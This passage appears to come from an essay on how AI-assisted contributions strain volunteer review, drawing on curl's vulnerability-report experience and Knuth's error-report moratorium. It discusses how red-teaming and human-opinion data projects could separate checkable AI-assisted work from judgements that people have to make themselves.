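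Well-written reports take longer to check than nonsensical ones, which can be dismissed quickly. Stenberg estimates in his October slides that a current report takes hours to days to check. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) also complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. He prefers reports that open with a short explanation in the submitter's own words, which a volunteer project could also require.

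The models are better at finding faults than at judging how serious they are. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that curl had asked to join, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The 11% can't be compared directly with April's 15% to 16%, because curl had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability and these findings came from a single service instead of a crowd.

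Most of curl's 36 ordinary bugs were worth fixing, but they came from unusual combinations of settings that no user was likely to try. A red-teaming project could similarly receive many reports of real but trivial failures. It could state in advance how often a failure must occur, or how much harm it must do, before anyone has to review it.

People who run the same tools also find the same faults. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has corrected his books from readers' reports for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he announced that he would not look at errors reported after November 25, 2026, until he had published updated lists of the known ones. AI had helped readers find errors faster than he could verify them, and a random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent reports were repeats. A hundred volunteers using the same model may therefore make far fewer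 distinct discoveries than a hundred people working independently.

curl has responded by sharing the work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that since October 26 people have had to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, so curl still handles the serious ones privately. A red-teaming project could make the same distinction between harmless failures and dangerous instructions.

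Automatic tests help as well. Proposed changes to curl's code have to pass about 200 automated checks before a person spends time on them, and in January Stenberg said that AI-written junk was not a problem there. *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) reports that curl was by then receiving so much AI-assisted code, some of it poor, that it limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. AI tools have also brought in useful newcomers. More people had contributed accepted code in 2026 than in any earlier year, according to *Daniel's week* (December 5, 2026), and Stenberg attributes this partly to the help and confidence that AI gives them.

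### Where AI help is harmless

If a project can check a result directly, it doesn't need to know whether a person or a model produced it. The project can replay an attack to see whether it works, and a program can score a feature label against the feature's activity. Gray Swan's chief executive says fewer people can now attack agents, but AI may let volunteers without much technical skill do so.

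But the contributor still has to add something. If volunteers only pass the task to a model, the project could run the model itself and would know which one it was using. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite studies in which AI assistance made different people's writing more alike. A collection of attacks written with AI might therefore contain fewer ideas, even if each attack works.

When researchers want to know what people think, an answer copied from an AI model is worthless, however sensible it looks. This applies when they ask whether a reply offends someone, which of two replies a person prefers, or whether people can understand a feature label, and when they test how well people answer a set of questions without help. Gold items would not expose the copying, because a good model would pass them.

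The surveyed researchers' opinions roughly follow this division. Of the 120 who answered, 61 accepted AI help in some circumstances, most often for correcting grammar, and 14 said it was never acceptable. Another 40 accepted it without limits where the use of AI was itself the subject of the study. Even grammar correction carries some risk in opinion data, since a model's light edits can change the meaning of an answer. A project that collects opinions from people writing in a second language could let them answer in their first language and arrange the translation itself.

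Many red-team records mix the two kinds of work. A volunteer could use AI to write the attack, because the project can replay it, but would have to rate the harm personally. The project could openly allow AI for the attacks and ask volunteers how they used it. They would have little reason to lie, whereas curl's reporters had reason to think an honest answer would count against them. A small group rating harm in supervised sessions would probably give more trustworthy data than a large group working unobserved.
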